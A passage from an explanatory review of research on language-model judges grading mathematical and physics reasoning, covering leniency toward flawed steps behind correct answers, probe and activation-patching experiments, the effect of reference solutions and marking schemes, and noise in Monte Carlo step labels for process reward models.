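At a time when models often graded mathematics incorrectly, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed telling judges to answer the question independently before grading. This helps a judge recognise a wrong answer, but it does little to help the judge find a bad step in reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

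Judges may also pass a step because it sounds right. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that o4-mini used phrases such as "does not follow" when it caught a planted bad step and "a valid next step" when it accepted one. Words like "let", "cancel" and "substitute" were more common in the bad steps it accepted, while fractions and roots were more common in those it caught. An explicit calculation is easier for a judge to check than a description of a procedure.

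### Reading validity from activations

What a judge writes may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so Sun and colleagues also looked inside four open models: GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one property from such a list. For activations **h**, it computes

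P(sound reasoning) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*))

where the weights **w** and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples. If a probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

The researchers used the activations at the end of each solution, before the judge began its evaluation. They trained the probe on sound solutions that the judge had passed and flawed ones that it had flagged. On new examples of these two kinds, the best probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate. On flawed solutions that the judge had passed, its accuracy fell below 50%, meaning it usually classified them as sound.

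Other probes followed the judge's reasoning from start to finish. When the judge went on to pass a flawed solution, the estimated probability that the solution's reasoning was sound started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the correct answer gradually overriding the judge's representation of the solution's reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the judge's verdict instead of the soundness of the steps, because the judge had passed every sound solution in the training data and flagged every flawed one. The probe would then classify every flaw the judge missed as sound, with more confidence as the verdict approached. The researchers checked that a probe trained on random labels performs at chance, but this doesn't show whether the original probe learned soundness or the verdict.

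A probe trained on all the groups, including the flaws the judge missed, partly avoids this problem. For GPT-oss-20B, it correctly classified 84% of shuffled solutions, while the judge flagged only 22.8%. The activations often distinguished shuffled solutions from sound ones even when the verdict did not, so the judge may have detected the disorder without treating it as an error. For missing premises, the probe was right 66.4% of the time and the judge 68.2%, which suggests that the judge failed to detect many of these flaws.

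Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, varied the validity of an argument independently of the truth of its conclusion. One argument has the premises that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats, and concludes that some dogs are canines. The conclusion is true but does not follow. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without written reasoning, it recognised as invalid 98.0% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5% of those with true conclusions.

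They then computed the average difference in activations between arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, and did the same for statements it called true and false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, while those for unrelated concepts showed little similarity. Adding the truth direction to the activations also shifted the model's judgements of validity, so judgements of truth and validity share part of their internal mechanism.

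However, written reasoning sharply reduced this bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured how much more accurate a model was when validity and truth agreed than when they conflicted. With written reasoning, this gap fell from 34.8 to 9.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 for Qwen3-14B. The judges of the flawed maths solutions reasoned at length and still missed many flaws, so overlapping representations probably aren't the whole explanation. Those judges could solve the problem again instead of checking the solution, whereas a judge of a two-premise argument can do little except check the inference.

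### Changing the answer but not the steps

Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer causes the lenient verdicts with a method called activation patching. It works as follows:

1. Take a flawed solution that the judge passed, for example one that ends in 4.
2. Change the answer to 5, run this version through the model, and save the activations at the answer.
3. Run the original version, but overwrite the activations at its answer with the saved ones.
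4. Let the judge write its evaluation and see whether the verdict changes.

The text still ends in 4, but the model processes the answer as if it were 5. The table shows how often this turned a pass into a fail, alongside the effect of changing the answer in the text.

| Judge | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
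| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Patching every layer reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, about as many as editing the text did. The last column shows the effect of patching only the layer where the probe had worked best, which was smaller but still substantial in most of the models. The activations at that layer therefore influence the verdict as well as correlate with it.

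This experiment answers the objection that the wrong-answer controls in the main comparison contain different flaws. Gemini 3 Flash could use any kind of error in those controls, such as miscalculating 18,000 − 3,000 as 12,000, which is easier to spot than a missing step. The researchers also tested 240 new controls that imitated the writing style of the original solutions, and five models still flagged 89% to nearly 100% of them, but these controls didn't match the type of flaw. Patching keeps the planted flaw the same, so the change in verdict must come from the answer. For each type of flaw tested, patching reversed between 40% and 67% of verdicts, and the differences between types weren't significant.

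But patching introduces a new error. If the steps lead to 4 and the solution appears to end in 5, a judge can reject it without finding the planted flaw. In a patched version of a circular solution to an algebra problem, GPT-oss-20B flagged that the answer had 22*a*⁵ where it should have 21*a*⁵, but did not mention the circular argument. The classification still counted this as catching the flaw. In another case, patching changed 9 hours to 10, and the judge passed the solution and called the answer correct.

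The experiment therefore shows that the answer strongly influences the verdict, but it doesn't show how many planted flaws the judges would have found without a correct answer. Counting only the rejections that name the planted flaw would give a better estimate. Patching the answers of sound solutions in the same way would show how many reversals come from answer checking alone. The swap test on physics chains avoids this problem because it leaves the chain unchanged.

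### Whether the planted flaws deserve a lower grade

People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step. Some of these solutions may be acceptable to a reasonable grader. For example, anyone who reads that 40 miles remain and that the second stop is 15 miles from the end can supply 40 − 15 = 25, so a teacher might not take off a mark for omitting it.

The instructions also leave room for doubt. They tell the judge to grade the validity of the reasoning and list logical leaps among the faults that earn a 1. But they reserve a 3 for solutions in which "All parts of the question are answered accurately and completely", which describes the answer more than the argument. The examples cover shuffled steps and missing premises, but not a missing step or a circular argument.

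Even a circular solution can contain some valid reasoning. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution presents the answer, 20 trucks, alongside invented principles, but it also describes 20 as the only number that gives 60 when added to its double. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, treated this description as equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60 and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues call the solution a rationalisation because it never writes the equation, but the judge's reading is defensible.

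Patching can't resolve this objection, because a wrong answer is an error under almost any grading convention. A formal proof system can resolve it for some chains, because it has explicit rules about what a step must include. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example in which a solver concluded "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges filled in the missing rule and accepted it. This is only one example, but it shows judges filling gaps even where the rules don't allow it.

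Missing premises are also hard to excuse, because the solution relies on facts that the question does not give. The three larger open models flagged 63% to 73% of these solutions and 88% to 100% of the circular ones. They did worst on shuffled and missing steps, where Qwen3-4B flagged only 17.2% and 13.7% respectively. A more forgiving convention would therefore raise these judges' scores considerably, though they would still miss many solutions built on invented facts.

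### Correct answers from students and from the judges themselves

Real students also reach correct answers by invalid methods. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied explanations from Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools. One question asks for (−8) − (−5). A student might say that 8 minus 5 is 3, so the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule gives the wrong answer for (−5) − (−8).

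Of 20,964 responses, 343 combined a correct answer with a misconception, and 71% of these came from two questions where a common misconception happens to give the right number. Sixty-one of the 343 were set aside for testing. Gemini 3 Flash found the misconception in 84% of them, and T5, a small model trained for the task, in 57%. When the answer was wrong, T5 found 98% of misconceptions.

These cases are so rare that Gemini 3 Flash would still raise about four false alarms for every misconception it found, even though it correctly passed 94% of the sound explanations. A larger thinking budget lowered its balanced accuracy from 87.6% to 86.2%.

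Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini 3 Flash on flawed model-written solutions to competition problems. It detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with correct answers. The errors behind correct answers may have been milder, as in the physics experiment, so the 10.5-point difference can't be attributed to the answer alone.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) had ten models judge flaws they had written themselves. Each model wrote a correct answer with a deliberately bad justification, then assessed the justification in a separate prompt. Chance-corrected agreement between the two stages averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 when both the answer and the justification were meant to be wrong. With correct answers, GPT-5 scored −0.05, slightly below chance, and GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00. A low score does not always mean the judge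 missed the flaw, because the model may have failed to write a bad justification.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "fallacy-oversight" and lists it among 12 biases of model judges. It defines the bias as ignoring logical errors in the steps and attending only to the result. In its example, a chain reaches the correct answer that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but on the faulty grounds that 3.8 has fewer digits.

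Their test found only a small effect. Six judges compared pairs of answers and kept the same preference in 91.7% to 98.5% of cases after a change designed to expose this bias. When nothing changed, they repeated their choice in 97.0% to 99.9% of cases. The largest gap between the two rates was about 8 points, for ChatGPT. This stability is weak evidence that the judges read the steps carefully, because a judge that missed every flaw could also keep its preference.

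### When the displayed answer is wrong

A final answer may make a reasoning chain look better even when the answer is wrong. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VERIFY* with 40 visual puzzles from Chinese civil service examinations. OpenAI's o1 solved 6 of them. Three open models then scored o1's chains by comparing them with human-written reasoning.

Average scores for o1's chains ranged from 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10, depending on the judge and the format. Bi and colleagues cite scores of up to 9.85 as evidence of overestimation, but the highest scores come from comparing the human reasoning with expanded versions of itself, which should score well. The o1 scores don't prove leniency either, since a chain can describe much of a puzzle correctly and still end with the wrong option.

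The more relevant comparison is between chains with and without o1's final choice. Including the choice raised the average score by 0.25 to 1.45 points for two DeepSeek judges, although most of the choices were wrong. Bi and colleagues suspect the choice makes a chain look complete. But including the choice lowered the scores from a third judge, Llama 3.3, by 0.15 to 0.25 points. The version with the choice also included the correct answer, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the choice.

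The chain can also influence how the answer is judged. In the study by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B passed far more wrong answers after seeing the chains, but the study also included stronger judges. The table covers the same factual questions, most of which the solver had answered wrongly. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published error rates.

| Judge | Answers passed without the chain | Answers passed with the chain | Balanced accuracy without the chain | Balanced accuracy with the chain |
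|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The chains made both stronger judges stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the ground truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%, so its balanced accuracy fell. Chains from a stronger solver, DeepSeek-V3.1, made every judge more lenient.

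To test whether fluency matters, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each chain, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, and left the answers unchanged. On a set where 44.8% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B judged 91.0% correct with the original chains, 61.0% when the statements came at the beginning, and 86.0% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the statements at the beginning and 39.2% with them at the end. The statements have no bearing on whether an answer is correct, though a judge may have some reason to distrust a solver that wanders off the subject. The judges in this study had to give verdicts without reasoning first, so judges that check the facts in writing might be less sensitive to such changes.

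## Worked solutions, marking schemes and wrong references

A judge that solves a problem itself may get it wrong, especially if it can see other answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported an early example in 2023. GPT-4 compared two weak chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, once in each order, for a total of 20 comparisons. A comparison counted as a failure if GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer.

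| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the question first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the answers with a reference in the prompt | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 wrote the references itself, in a separate prompt that did not show the chatbots' answers, so the references gave it no outside knowledge. They helped because GPT-4 often repeated the chatbots' mistakes when it could see their answers while solving a question. Ten questions are too few to establish the difference between 6 failures and 3, and GPT-4 is an old model. The test also covered only incorrect answers, so it doesn't show whether a reference helps a judge find flawed steps behind a correct answer.

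### Proofs graded with four kinds of help

Stronger evidence comes from proofs, which often have no final answer to compare, so the reference is a worked solution, a marking scheme or both. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ProofBench dataset, built from 145 competition problems. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

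One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. Its marking scheme awards points as follows:

1. Reducing the problem to a simpler case earns 1 point.
2. Showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position earns 2.
3. Deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row earns 2.
4. Proving that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct earns 2.

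The scheme also caps the score at 5 if the proof in the last step is flawed, and gives nothing for checking specific examples.

Six models then scored the proofs with no reference, with the worked solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. For a problem with *n* proofs, Ma and colleagues define bias as

Bias = (1/*n*) × Σ (judge's score − experts' score)

and average it over the problems. A positive bias means that the judge was too lenient by the experts' standard, which makes it a direct measure of inflation if the experts' scores represent merit.

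| Judge | No reference | Worked solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.924 | 0.478 | −0.381 | −0.008 |
| GPT-5 | 1.034 | 0.799 | −0.175 | 0.295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.496 | 1.285 | 0.151 | 0.626 |
| o4-mini | 1.569 | 0.950 | 0.309 | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.581 | 2.450 | 0.422 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4o | 2.614 | 1.887 | 1.001 | 1.824 |

Without a reference, every judge was too lenient. DeepSeek-R1's scores, for example, were roughly twice the experts' average of about 2.4. A worked solution reduced this leniency in all six judges, and a marking scheme reduced it much further.

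A worked solution alone helped some judges only a little. DeepSeek-R1 still gave far too many points, and its bias fell only from 2.581 to 2.450. It became somewhat better at ranking proofs of the same problem, as its rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.10 to 0.29. Srivatsa and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit when they gave judges a correct solution and asked them to locate errors. A judge still has to work out which differences from the solution matter and how much.

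For o3, bias fell from 0.924 to 0.478 when Ma and colleagues added the worked solution, and to −0.008 when they also added the marking scheme. However, adding the solution to the scheme raised all six judges' scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This corrected o3, which was slightly harsh with the scheme alone, but moved the other five further from the experts.

A bias near zero can also hide large errors in both directions. The average absolute error of o3 was 1.68 points without a reference and still 0.96 with both a worked solution and a marking scheme. ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, takes the median of five such o3 runs and has an average absolute error of 0.93.

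Ma and colleagues also had ProofGrader choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 new problems. The experts gave its choices an average score of 4.14, close to the 4.62 that perfect choices would have received. Choices by an o3 judge that could only call each proof correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, partly because the judge could not rank proofs that received the same verdict.

### Why judges without references gave too many points

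Ma and colleagues think that a judge needs a reference to assess how far a proof has progressed towards a solution. They compared o3's scores with no reference and with both a worked solution and a marking scheme. On proofs that experts scored from 0 to 2, o3's scores without a reference were too high by 1.7 points on average. On proofs scored from 5 to 7, they were 0.8 points lower than its scores with both references. The references therefore spread the scores out as well as lowering them overall.

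One of the proofs, for a 2022 Putnam competition problem, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the values it has to cover. With the references, o3 identified this error and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it graded the proof as essentially correct and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two sets of scores differed most and found that 80% looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental error.

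The judge's own ability also seems to matter. Without references, o3 scored solutions 1.4 points too high on problems it could not solve well. On problems it could solve, references raised the scores it gave by 0.9 points.

The evidence that a judge's ability matters is not conclusive. Hard problems also tend to have worse proofs, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a judge struggles with hard problems or with bad proofs. Any poorly informed judge that gives middling scores will also be too generous to bad proofs and too harsh on good ones, whatever the reason for its uncertainty.

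Even with both a worked solution and a marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-scored its own proofs by 1.42 points and under-scored o3's by 0.09. This could be favouritism, but DeepSeek-R1 also over-scored Gemini's proofs by 0.96 points, so the proofs may have looked better than they were.

### How much of the agreement is built in

The experts graded with the same marking schemes that the judges received. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from the worked solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. If a scheme gives two points for a step that deserves none, the experts and the judge may both award them and so agree on a score that is too high. The experts could also consult a model's judgement of each proof, which might have brought their scores closer to the judges'.

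The grading had some protections against this. The experts were told to treat the scheme as a guide and to credit valid alternatives. Two of them independently scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested the problem by giving o3 the same worked solution but a different marking scheme from the one the experts had used.

| References given to o3 | Average error | Bias |
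|---|---|---|
| None | 1.680 | 0.924 |
| Worked solution only | 1.330 | 0.478 |
| Solution and the experts' scheme | 0.964 | −0.008 |
| Solution and a new scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.156 | 0.219 |
| Solution and a new scheme by o3 | 1.196 | 0.020 |

With a new marking scheme, about 70% of the total reduction in error remains, but less than half of the scheme's own contribution does. Adding the experts' scheme to the worked solution reduced the error by 0.37 points, while adding a new one reduced it by only 0.13 to 0.17. The difference came from using the same scheme as the experts. Part of it is harmless, because two reasonable schemes can give different numbers of points for the same partial progress.

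The correction of leniency is more robust, because bias remained small with both new schemes. Results on proofs from two much weaker solvers also support it. About 70% of these proofs earned 0, and whether a proof deserves any points depends less on how a scheme divides the points. On this set, DeepSeek-R1's average error fell from 3.65 points without references to 0.75 with both references, and o3's fell from 1.76 to 0.49.

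A marking scheme can also mislead a judge by giving it a list of items to match. Ma and colleagues examined 50 proofs on which ProofGrader had made large errors. ProofGrader overrated some proofs that contained the lemmas and final condition the scheme led it to expect but rested on a false central claim. It also treated some fatal errors as missing justifications. In other cases it was too harsh. For example, when a solver made a false start and then gave a complete, correct proof, ProofGrader deducted points for the abandoned attempt, while the experts graded the final proof.

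### Flawed proofs that resemble the worked solution

The proofs in ProofBench were solvers' own attempts, so many of the bad ones probably looked different from the worked solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made flawed proofs that were harder to tell apart from it. They started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points. The most common errors were logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts then graded the resulting 48 proofs.

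Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The best judge reached 0.53 without references, and no judge reached 0.70 even with both a worked solution and a marking scheme.

References usually helped, but less reliably than in ProofBench. Fourteen judges graded the proofs with and without references (a model's thinking and non-thinking modes count as separate judges). In single runs, references raised agreement with the experts for ten judges and lowered it for four, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. Average error fell for nine judges and rose for five. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to follow the worked solution and invented content instead.

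More surprisingly, 18 of 20 judges were too lenient when given both references, including GPT-5 by 1.0 points and GPT-4o by 3.1. Some of the 18 had been too harsh without references.

| Judge | Bias with no reference | Bias with both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two modes | −0.4 and −0.6 | 1.3 and 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without thinking | −2.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | −0.9 | 0.3 |
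| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without thinking | −2.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking | −1.4 | −0.6 |

All of these scores rose when the judges had the references, whereas all six judges in ProofBench gave lower scores with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average size of the errors barely changed in either mode, so the references mostly made the judge too lenient instead of too harsh.

The most likely reason is that Ospanov and colleagues made the flawed proofs by inserting a few errors into correct solutions. Such a proof still matches the worked solution almost everywhere, so a judge that compares the two may miss the line that differs. A matching final answer made judges pass flawed physics chains in a similar way, but here most of the argument matches too. A solver that has memorised a published proof and reproduces it with a mistake could also benefit from this.

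The two studies also used different judges, prompts and problems, so resemblance to the worked solution may not be the whole explanation. It also does not explain why the judges were so harsh without references. A better test would insert the same kinds of error into a correct proof that uses a different method from the worked solution. If resemblance causes the leniency, the judges should be less lenient with that proof.

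Changing how a judge grades can reduce its leniency even when it sees the same references. In Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader, a judge first argues for every score from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair these arguments are over repeated rounds, returning to scores that look promising or that it has examined least. Compared with a majority vote of 16 ordinary runs using the same references, MABGrader reduced Gemini 3 Pro's bias from 1.38 to 0.34 and Kimi K2.5's from 2.15 to 0.20. However, Qwen3.5-27B went from scoring 1.81 too high to 0.98 too low.

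### False solutions in physics marking

The worked solutions in the research so far were correct. In their separate study of physics marking, Yeadon and colleagues also tested false ones. GPT-3.5 had answered 1,151 questions from British school examinations and university textbooks, and three people had marked each answer. Five newer models then marked the answers with no solution, the correct solution, and a false one.

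DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the five judges, made the false solutions by changing the correct ones mechanically, for instance by flipping a sign, doubling the main number or multiplying it by ten. The table shows results for the average of the five judges' marks. Error is a share of the marks available, and the rank correlation measures how closely the judges' ordering of the answers matches the human markers' ordering.

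| Solution given to the judges | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.772 |

The correct solution reduced the average error by about a third, which supports using references. The false one made the error two and a half times as large as with no solution, and it distorted the marks for good answers most. On the 652 questions where the human markers gave full marks, judges with the false solution took off between 29% and 60% of the marks on average, depending on the model. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks.

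The ranking held up much better than the marks. Suppose three answers deserve 100%, 50% and 0%, and a judge shown a false solution gives them 60%, 30% and 0%. The average error is 20 percentage points, but the order is still right. Yeadon and colleagues describe the rank order as intact, which is slightly too strong, since GPT-5.2's correlation fell from 0.803 to 0.640 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.724 to 0.589.

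There was also only one answer per question, so the correlation measures how judges rank answers to different questions, each with its own false solution. It doesn't measure whether a judge could pick the best of several chains for one question, as many training methods require. If every correct chain conflicts with the same false solution, the ranking could be much less accurate.

For essays, the same study found the opposite: the marks looked accurate but the ranking was useless. When the judges received five sets of sample essays with their marks, the error of their averaged mark fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2, but the rank correlation with human marks stayed close to zero (0.088 without the samples and 0.034 with them). The samples showed the judges what marks were typical, but not which essays were better. The human markers barely agreed on the order either, so there was little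 consensus for a judge to match.

### When judges reject the reference

Yeadon and colleagues wanted their judges to recognise correct physics even when shown a false solution, and the judges trusted that solution too much. Lee and colleagues set the opposite standard in their experiment on short factual questions. They wanted the judge to follow the reference even if it was wrong, and many judges trusted it too little.

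On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the responses that agreed with the reference, but it also rejected 85.5% of the responses that gave the true answer. It mostly passed a response only if the response agreed with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which was usually impossible.

The small model Qwen3-4B behaved differently in thinking mode, where it tended to accept any response that matched either the reference or the true answer. It accepted 92.7% of the responses that agreed with the reference and rejected only 24.0% of those that gave the true answer.

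The studies also differ in how plausible their wrong references were, which could change how much judges trusted them. The false physics solutions were slight alterations of correct ones, so they looked plausible. Random replacements in the factual study could be absurd, such as naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. When Lee and colleagues chose plausible replacements instead, GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on science questions fell from 48.7 points to 22.0, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 59.8 to 13.2.

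The judge's instructions also matter. The physics judges had to compare each answer strictly with the solution and return only a mark. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on random replacements to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason before the verdict increased the loss to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge. With plausible replacements, however, reasoning reduced the loss to 17.8 points.

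A judge is therefore most likely to follow a false reference when the error is plausible, the judge has no firm answer of its own, and the prompt tells it to rely on the reference. All three conditions probably applied to many of the physics questions. The physics study did not vary them separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. Giving the judges absurd solutions, or a prompt that lets them question the solution, would help separate their effects.

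When grading reasoning chains, plausible errors in the reference are the greater danger, because accidental mistakes in answer keys tend to be plausible. The prompt can also state whether the judge should treat the reference as final or check it.

### What a longer reference adds, and what it may cost

Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 gives 1/4, but so does cancelling the sixes, so the final answer alone doesn't distinguish the two methods. A worked solution that divides by 16 gives the judge a valid argument to compare with the cancellation. A marking scheme can award points only for dividing by a common factor and explicitly give none for cancelling digits. It also specifies how many points a given error loses, which neither a final answer nor a worked solution does.

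However, longer references can lead a judge to penalise chains that are correct but different. A solver might simplify 16/64 by halving the top and bottom four times. This is valid, but a judge that requires the worked solution's step of dividing by 16 would mark it down.

The physics marking study contains some evidence that showing judges the correct solution can also lead them to reject correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues looked for cases in which all five judges disagreed completely with the human markers. When shown the correct solution, the judges all gave full marks to 2 worthless answers, down from 13 without it, but they all gave zero to 12 fully correct answers, up from 9.

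One of the worthless answers concerned the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 had calculated the force from the water but left out the pressure of the air above it, so its result was about seven times too small. All five judges accepted this answer when they had no solution. A judge who has the correct number can spot such an error immediately, but the number is less helpful for judging estimates, rounding and differently worded explanations. In one of the unduly harsh cases, the judges gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards because the official answer was 9.4.

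These numbers are small, and most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so the numbers are better evidence about equivalent answers than about alternative derivations. For proofs, Ma and colleagues varied how strictly the judges had to follow the marking scheme, with the worked solution also in the prompt.

| Judge | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict |
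|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.008 | −0.304 | 0.964 | 1.095 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.626 | 0.316 | 1.342 | 1.231 |
| o4-mini | 0.762 | 0.396 | 1.367 | 1.266 |

Strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores by similar amounts. This helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had been too lenient, but made o3 too harsh. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong judge can match an unfamiliar argument to the equivalent points in a marking scheme, while a weaker one awards too many marks when allowed to do this.

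The marking schemes may also favour one method. The experts who reviewed them noted that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the organisers' scheme gave credit for proving a weaker bound by any method, but the model-written scheme gave credit for steps towards the official proof, so a solver who made real progress another way could get no credit.

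None of these studies directly measures the penalty for alternative methods, because none separates correct proofs that follow the reference from correct proofs that don't. Grading both groups with and without the reference would measure it. If the reference lowered scores only for the proofs that don't follow it, the judge would be penalising the choice of method.

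## Step labels and chain verdicts derived from final answers

The references discussed so far were part of a judge's prompt, so researchers could remove them and compare the scores. Researchers cannot make this comparison for many process reward models, which see no reference answer when they score the steps of a chain but were trained on labels computed from reference answers.

### How Monte Carlo labelling works

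Step labels from people are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced a way to produce them automatically. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it by random sampling, known as a Monte Carlo method:

1. Cut a chain off after step *t*.
2. Have a model, called the completer, continue from there to a final answer *N* times. Their experiments used *N* = 8.
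3. Compare each final answer *a*ⱼ with the reference answer *a*.
4. Turn the matches into a label for step *t*.

Soft label = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ 1[*a*ⱼ = *a*]

Hard label = 1 if at least one *a*ⱼ equals *a*, and 0 otherwise

Nobody checks the step itself, so the label measures its utility and not its validity.

Suppose a strong completer and a weak one continue chains for simplifying 16/64. The strong one calculates reliably and often rechecks earlier work, while the weak one always gets 64 ÷ 16 wrong.

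| Latest step in the chain | Sound? | Strong completer reaches 1/4 | Weak completer reaches 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the top and bottom by 16 | Yes | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 64 ÷ 16 is 3 | No | 6 of 8, after correcting the mistake | 0 of 8 |
| Cancel the sixes | No | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With the strong completer, the false division gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, so the hard rule counts all three steps as correct. With the weak completer, the sound step gets 0 and only the invalid cancellation passes.

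Sampling more continuations would not fix this. If the completer reaches the correct answer from a step with probability *p*, then with *N* continuations the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.1, this is 57% with 8 continuations and 99.9% with 64. The increase is the same whether the step is sound but hard for a weak completer to continue, or false but occasionally repaired by the completer.

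### How noisy the labels are

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise by applying Monte Carlo labelling to chains from PROCESSBENCH, where experts had already marked the first error. The Monte Carlo and expert labels differed on 56.2% of the chains when Llama-3.1-8B was the completer and on 51.8% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was.

Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on questions the completer seldom solved. For the Qwen completer, labels that placed the error too late or missed it were concentrated on questions the completer usually solved, where it could recover from a bad step. Overall, the labels were still more accurate on questions the completer could solve.

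The remedy in *SCAN* uses the completer's self-confidence, which is the share of its unaided attempts at a question that reach the correct answer. The method drops questions with low self-confidence. For steps close to the first apparent error, it also adjusts the soft label for the completer's ability:

Adjusted label = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1)

If 3 of 8 continuations succeed and the completer solves the question 75% of the time unaided, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Disagreement with the experts fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen, probably partly because the remaining questions were easier for the completer.

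This does not help with flawed chains that reach correct answers. If a chain ends correctly on a high-confidence question, *SCAN* marks every step as correct without running any continuations. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in such chains stay undetected. They found that adding some synthetic problems made their model much worse, and suspect that many of these problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers. A wrong reference answer can cause sound steps to be labeled 0.

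PROCESSBENCH scores a model by its F1, the harmonic mean of two shares:

F1 = 2*uv* / (*u* + *v*)

where *u* is the share of flawed chains in which the model identifies the first error, and *v* is the share of clean chains it passes. The best *SCAN* model averaged 59.1 over the four problem sets, compared with 56.5 for a similar model trained on human labels. On the olympiad problems of OlympiadBench, it located more errors than the human-labelled model (44.2% against 35.7%) but passed only 47.8% of the clean chains, against 87.3%. A completer that often fails to continue from sound steps could teach this kind of harshness.

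### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on labels from a different source. They tested each version on PROCESSBENCH and in a best-of-8 test. In the best-of-8 test, the model picks the highest-scoring of eight chains and gets credit if that chain's final answer is correct.

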